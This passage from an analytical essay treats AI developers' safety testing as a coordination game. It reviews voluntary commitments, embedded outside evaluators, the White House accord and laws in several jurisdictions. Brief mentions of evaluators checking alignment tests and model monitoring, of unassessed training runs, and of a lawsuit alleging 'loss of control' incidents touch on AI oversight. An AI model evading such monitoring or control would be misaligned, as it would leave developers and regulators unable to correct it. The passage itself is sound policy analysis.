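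Deliberate misuse fits the minimum-effort game better than accidents do. Someone who wants help with an attack can try several models and use the one with the weakest safeguards, so careful testing by three developers offers little protection if the fourth is careless. Here too, whether the misuse harms the other three developers depends on how customers and governments react.

### Testing methods that everyone can use

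Some safety work has the opposite structure. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour and publishes it, the others can use it, and a second, worse method adds little. Economists call this a best-shot good, because its supply depends on the largest contribution. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a related game in which two players each try to protect a common system and only one needs to succeed. In that game, each player wants to do less when the other does more.

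Suppose a new method would cut the cost of testing from 5 to 3 per unit. At an effort of 40, it would save each developer 80 and all four 320. As with the cost of arranging an agreement, no developer would pay more than its own saving to develop the method, and each would rather wait for another to pay. If one developer committed to developing it, the others would stop their own work on it. That is efficient here, whereas in a minimum-effort game the aim is for the others to match the commitment.

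Once the method exists, it makes it easier for developers to coordinate on testing. With c at 3, the confidence each developer needs in each rival falls from 0.941 to 0.794. The gain from racing also has to exceed 3 before skipping tests becomes the best choice whatever the others do. Joint safety research, which OpenAI recommends as a way to build cooperation, can therefore help even if it creates no trust. But developers still have to apply the method, and they can't tell who is using it just because they share it.

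### Weak safety rules

A legal minimum meant to raise the lowest effort can lower it instead. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how this can happen in a model where one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use. Each can improve its safety and performance, and they share the revenue. If a rule requires only the second company to reach a certain level of safety, the first can do less, knowing that the second must make up the difference. The rule can make the finished product less safe when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached without the rule.

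For a broad class of cost functions, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without it. A rule that applies only to the general-purpose developer never has this effect. Suitable requirements for both companies can increase safety and make both better off, because the general-purpose developer can invest more without worrying that the other company will cut back.

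The companies in this model are partners in a supply chain, and one's safety work can replace the other's, which isn't possible under the minimum rule. If the law required all four developers to test at 20 or more, each would be guaranteed at least 220 by testing at 20, compared with 200 by testing at 0 now. But testing at 40 would still require as much confidence in the others as it does now. A weak rule would therefore help a group that was stuck at 0, but it could also lead a group that might have reached 40 to settle nearer 20, by making the legal minimum the obvious level to expect from the others.

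A strong rule is more valuable when developers are tempted to race. With a racing gain of 2, every developer skips testing and earns 200. A rule that made all four test at a level of 40 would give each 240, so a developer could sincerely ask for the rule while doing no testing until it took effect.

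## Developers' commitments to safety testing

While governments decide on such rules, AI developers have made their own promises. How much a promise can influence other developers depends on whom it binds, how much testing it requires and on what condition, who can check it, and what happens if it is broken. The table gives these details for the main voluntary commitments and for the laws that come closest to requiring tests. METR, which appears in two rows, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

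| Commitment or law | Binds | Requires | Condition about rivals | Who can check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A published framework with the company's own risk thresholds | None | Anyone can see whether a framework exists | No set penalty |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI | Tests for severe risks, and safeguards to match | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Mainly OpenAI | No set penalty |
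| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic | Risk reports and safety roadmaps | Reportedly no pause without a significant lead | METR has reviewed several risk reports | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 2026 | Anthropic | Access for outsiders | None | METR and others | METR can publish its findings |
| OpenAI's pledge to match them, 2026 | OpenAI | Access for outsiders | None stated | Four outside organisations | They can publish, with redactions |
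| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside audit | None | An auditor that each company hires | No legal penalty |
| California and New York laws | Large developers | A published framework, which the developer must follow | None | State authorities | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | None | The EU's AI Office | Fines |

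The voluntary commitments mostly concern documents, controls and access rather than how much testing developers will do. In the four-developer example, this is like each developer knowing that its rivals had promised to test, but not whether they meant 10 or 40.

### Frameworks and if-then commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risks and a plan for staying below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

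METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models against them, so outsiders could check little beyond whether a framework existed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that tested carefully but published little would score badly.

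Most of the frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model shows a certain dangerous ability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy this way. The "if" refers to the developer's own model, not its rivals, so in the minimum-effort game the commitment is unconditional. A developer that keeps it goes on testing at 40 even if the others stay at 0. This reassures the others but is risky for the developer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given themselves a way out of the commitment.

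### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

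If the fourth developer cuts its testing to 20 while the other three stay at 40, each of the three earns 120. If they use such a clause to follow it down to 20, they each earn 220. The fourth earns 220 either way, so the clause gives it no new reason to cut. Like a matching rule, the clause makes a high commitment less risky for the developer that makes it, and it does not hurt the others as long as only a real shortfall triggers it. False alarms would do harm, so OpenAI has good reason to confirm and announce any change.

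But the clause only lets OpenAI do less when its rivals do less. A full matching commitment would also oblige it to do more when they do more, which could raise the minimum. Without that obligation, four developers with such clauses could stay at whatever level the least careful of them started from. The clause also leaves the decision to OpenAI, and any developer in the world could trigger it, including one that never promised anything.

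If developers gain from racing, a developer's readiness to cut its own testing can also deter others from cutting theirs. With a racing gain of 2, a developer does better by skipping all testing than by joining the others at 40, unless the others respond by quickly cutting their own testing below 20. OpenAI's clause is too cautious to be much of a threat, and that caution is better for the public.

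Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race, not on its rivals' safety efforts, so Anthropic need not pause if a rival is close behind, even a careful one. The promise therefore lapses when the race is close, which is when a rival most needs the assurance. In a matching commitment, Anthropic would instead promise to pause if certain rivals did, and would name someone to confirm the pauses.

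The change still has some merit. If rivals already doubted that Anthropic would pause alone and let them overtake it, the old pledge did little to reassure them, and breaking it would have made Anthropic's other promises less believable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for this and names no outside judge, so other developers can't rely on his statement.

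### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei made a promise that others could check more easily. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models, verify that it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did, and he called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. According to Outlook India, Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the same approach.

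When two developers move in turn, theory predicts that one goes first and the other follows, as happened here. But giving access is much less of a burden on a developer than high testing effort, and the term "employee-like" left room for disagreement about what OpenAI had promised to match.

The argument began with publication rights. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express and based on unnamed sources, says that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic gave METR access, on terms set out in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November, giving access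 to four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, has published some of the most detailed terms. The table compares the two arrangements, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
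| Period | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Company's power over reports | No veto; can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's reply | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

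OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and may also test its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

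Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Other critics object to the limits on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

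Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has matched part of what Anthropic did. This still gives outsiders more access than before, and it came within about two months of the pledge. But a rival couldn't tell from either set of terms whether OpenAI tests as thoroughly as Anthropic, because they specify what evaluators may see, not how much testing the developer must do.

Amodei expects other companies to follow because they compete for recruits, a reason that has little to do with reassurance. In his second essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the developers' game, this is a negative racing gain, because a developer gains by being more careful than its rivals. If that gain were 1 per unit, the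 confidence a developer needs in each rival would fall from 0.941 to 0.874. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he acknowledges that competition also pushes companies to be less careful.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also sell services together. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

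An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient, and rivals know this. Two studies of the chemical industry's certification scheme found no significant average effect on accidents or emissions, which is grounds for concern. Pooled funding would help, because no single developer could then threaten to take its business elsewhere.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord*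 adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the standards matter more. If the companies adopt the same standards and publish them, each will know the minimum the others have promised to do. They will learn little more from the accord than they did from the Seoul commitments if each company writes its own standards in private.

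Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the signing but didn't sign. Chinese developers are also outside the accord. Under the minimum rule, a few outsiders can undo a large agreement. In the running example, suppose all six signatories were certain to test at 40 and two outsiders each independently had a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that both outsiders would test at 40 is 81%, which is below the 83% a signatory needs to justify testing at that level itself.

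### Which laws set a minimum

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers its duties under the EU's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

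These laws mainly require disclosure, but they also oblige developers to keep the promises they publish. They don't set how much developers must promise, and they may make developers more cautious about what they promise. A developer that could be fined for promising 40 and delivering 30 can avoid the fine by promising 20.

The EU AI Act comes closer to a binding minimum. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and run its own evaluation. The law sets no required number of tests, so the minimum in practice will depend on what the AI Office accepts. The office can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

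Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit makes testing easier to check, but it sets a minimum only if the auditor applies a standard that the developer didn't write. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt with auditors. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which is a private return on safety work.

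Developers can also be sued without having broken a promise to each other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If courts make careless developers pay, testing becomes worthwhile for a developer even when it is less confident that its rivals will test.

### What evaluators can measure

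Some inputs to safety testing are easy to count. Apollo's six people worked for four months, or 24 person-months, though this measures the evaluators' effort and not OpenAI's. A developer could publish similar figures for its own testing staff, or the number of weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Thoroughness is harder to judge. OpenAI points out that a model's results depend on the tools and software that surround it during a test. A developer that tests a model with poor tools can therefore honestly report that it found nothing dangerous. Even with good access, outsiders may have too much material to examine. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't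 look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

Models that a company uses only internally are harder still to check, because outsiders can't try them. OpenAI's first assessments cover training and internal use, which improves on testing a model just before release. But one of them, METR's alignment assessment, concerns a single training run that OpenAI knows about in advance. If a developer had ten runs and was careless with one of the nine that weren't assessed, this kind of assessment would miss it. An evaluator who picked one of the ten at random would find the careless run only 10% of the time, but the developer would face that risk on every run.

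The evidence that would persuade rivals may also help them compete. METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

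This is a real loss for the public, because readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. It matters less for coordination on testing. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives a reason to keep information about capability from rivals anyway. Rivals need to see how carefully a developer tests, and much of that information is less sensitive. METR's right to say when redactions affect its findings is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a trade secret from a gap in the evidence.

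Reuters also reported that the companies were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect secrets but make it harder to compare the two companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare them if it used separate teams and a common report format. A second evaluator with different methods could catch errors shared by METR's reports.

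### Pausing together

Testing can reveal a danger serious enough to justify a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails certain tests, its developer should pause some of its work and other developers should pause related work. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or law.

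A joint pause limits the danger and also makes it easier for developers to test honestly. A developer that must pause alone after finding a danger falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If its rivals also pause, it does not fall behind.

In the United States, such an agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors that limit competition, and companies that agree to delay new models are agreeing to supply less for a time. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. Good intentions aren't a sure defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because doing so would endanger public safety.

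Joint testing is easier to defend than a pause, because it doesn't directly limit what companies sell and courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against its harm to competition. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter developers from testing together and sharing information even when this would clearly do good. Official guidance on what is allowed would reduce that fear at little cost.

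Developers can also act separately. Anthropic didn't need anyone's agreement to admit METR, and OpenAI could decide on its own to do the same. But a public offer to pause if named rivals also pause might look like an invitation to make an unlawful agreement. Conditional commitments therefore carry the most legal risk, although in theory they do the most to solve the coordination problem. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The accord provides for regular meetings to set standards, but it is voluntary and doesn't change antitrust law.

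The legal question reflects a reasonable suspicion that the leading companies would set a pace that suited them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic could be right about the danger even if its motive were selfish, but the possibility of a selfish motive is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to decide when a pause begins and ends. A minimum level of testing raises less suspicion than a limit on progress, if smaller developers can afford it.

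### Deciding how much to test and what to publish

A developer can begin with the testing that is worth its cost whatever its rivals do, because it reduces accidents, makes products safer or makes recruitment easier. Before testing further, the developer has to consider how likely it is that all its rivals will do the same, which can be unlikely even if each of them probably will.

Any public commitment should be specific enough for a rival to copy. The chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction" let companies comply while doing very little. A developer could instead commit to a specific number of testing staff, a minimum testing period before release and a list of tests. It could also say whether these commitments cover models it uses only internally.

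Committing unconditionally to a modest level and promising to match others above it is safer for a developer than committing unconditionally to the maximum. A developer that commits to 20 and offers to match the others up to 40 earns 100 if they stay at 0, whereas a developer that commits unconditionally to 40 earns nothing. Because promises to match can leave everyone at 0, the offer should also set 40 as the starting point and let developers move down only when someone has verifiably fallen short. Lawyers would need to review the wording first.

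If the developer wants a clause that lets it reduce its effort when a rival does, OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts and announce the change are worth copying. The clause should also state what would make the developer restore its effort, because otherwise one careless competitor could permanently lower everyone's effort.

It makes sense for a developer to publish details of its testing effort and give the most sensitive evidence about capability to an evaluator. The evaluator's report has to reach rivals before they commit their own money. The developer should also let the evaluator say publicly what it couldn't see, because a clean report is of little use to readers who don't know what it covered.

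An explanation can help as much as the commitment itself. Leaders in the Florida experiments, who could write to their groups, did far better at reviving failed groups than leaders in the Nottingham experiments, who couldn't. A developer can explain why everyone gains from thorough testing and propose a date for all developers to start, such as the accord's deadline of 31 January 2027. It is better to try this early, because groups that had a leader from the start did better than groups that got one after ten rounds of failure.

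None of this will work on a rival that gains more by skipping tests than it loses through a shared accident. A developer facing such rivals can still publish methods that make testing cheaper for everyone, which reduces what rivals gain by skipping it. The developer also has good reason to support a legal minimum for testing, with real penalties.
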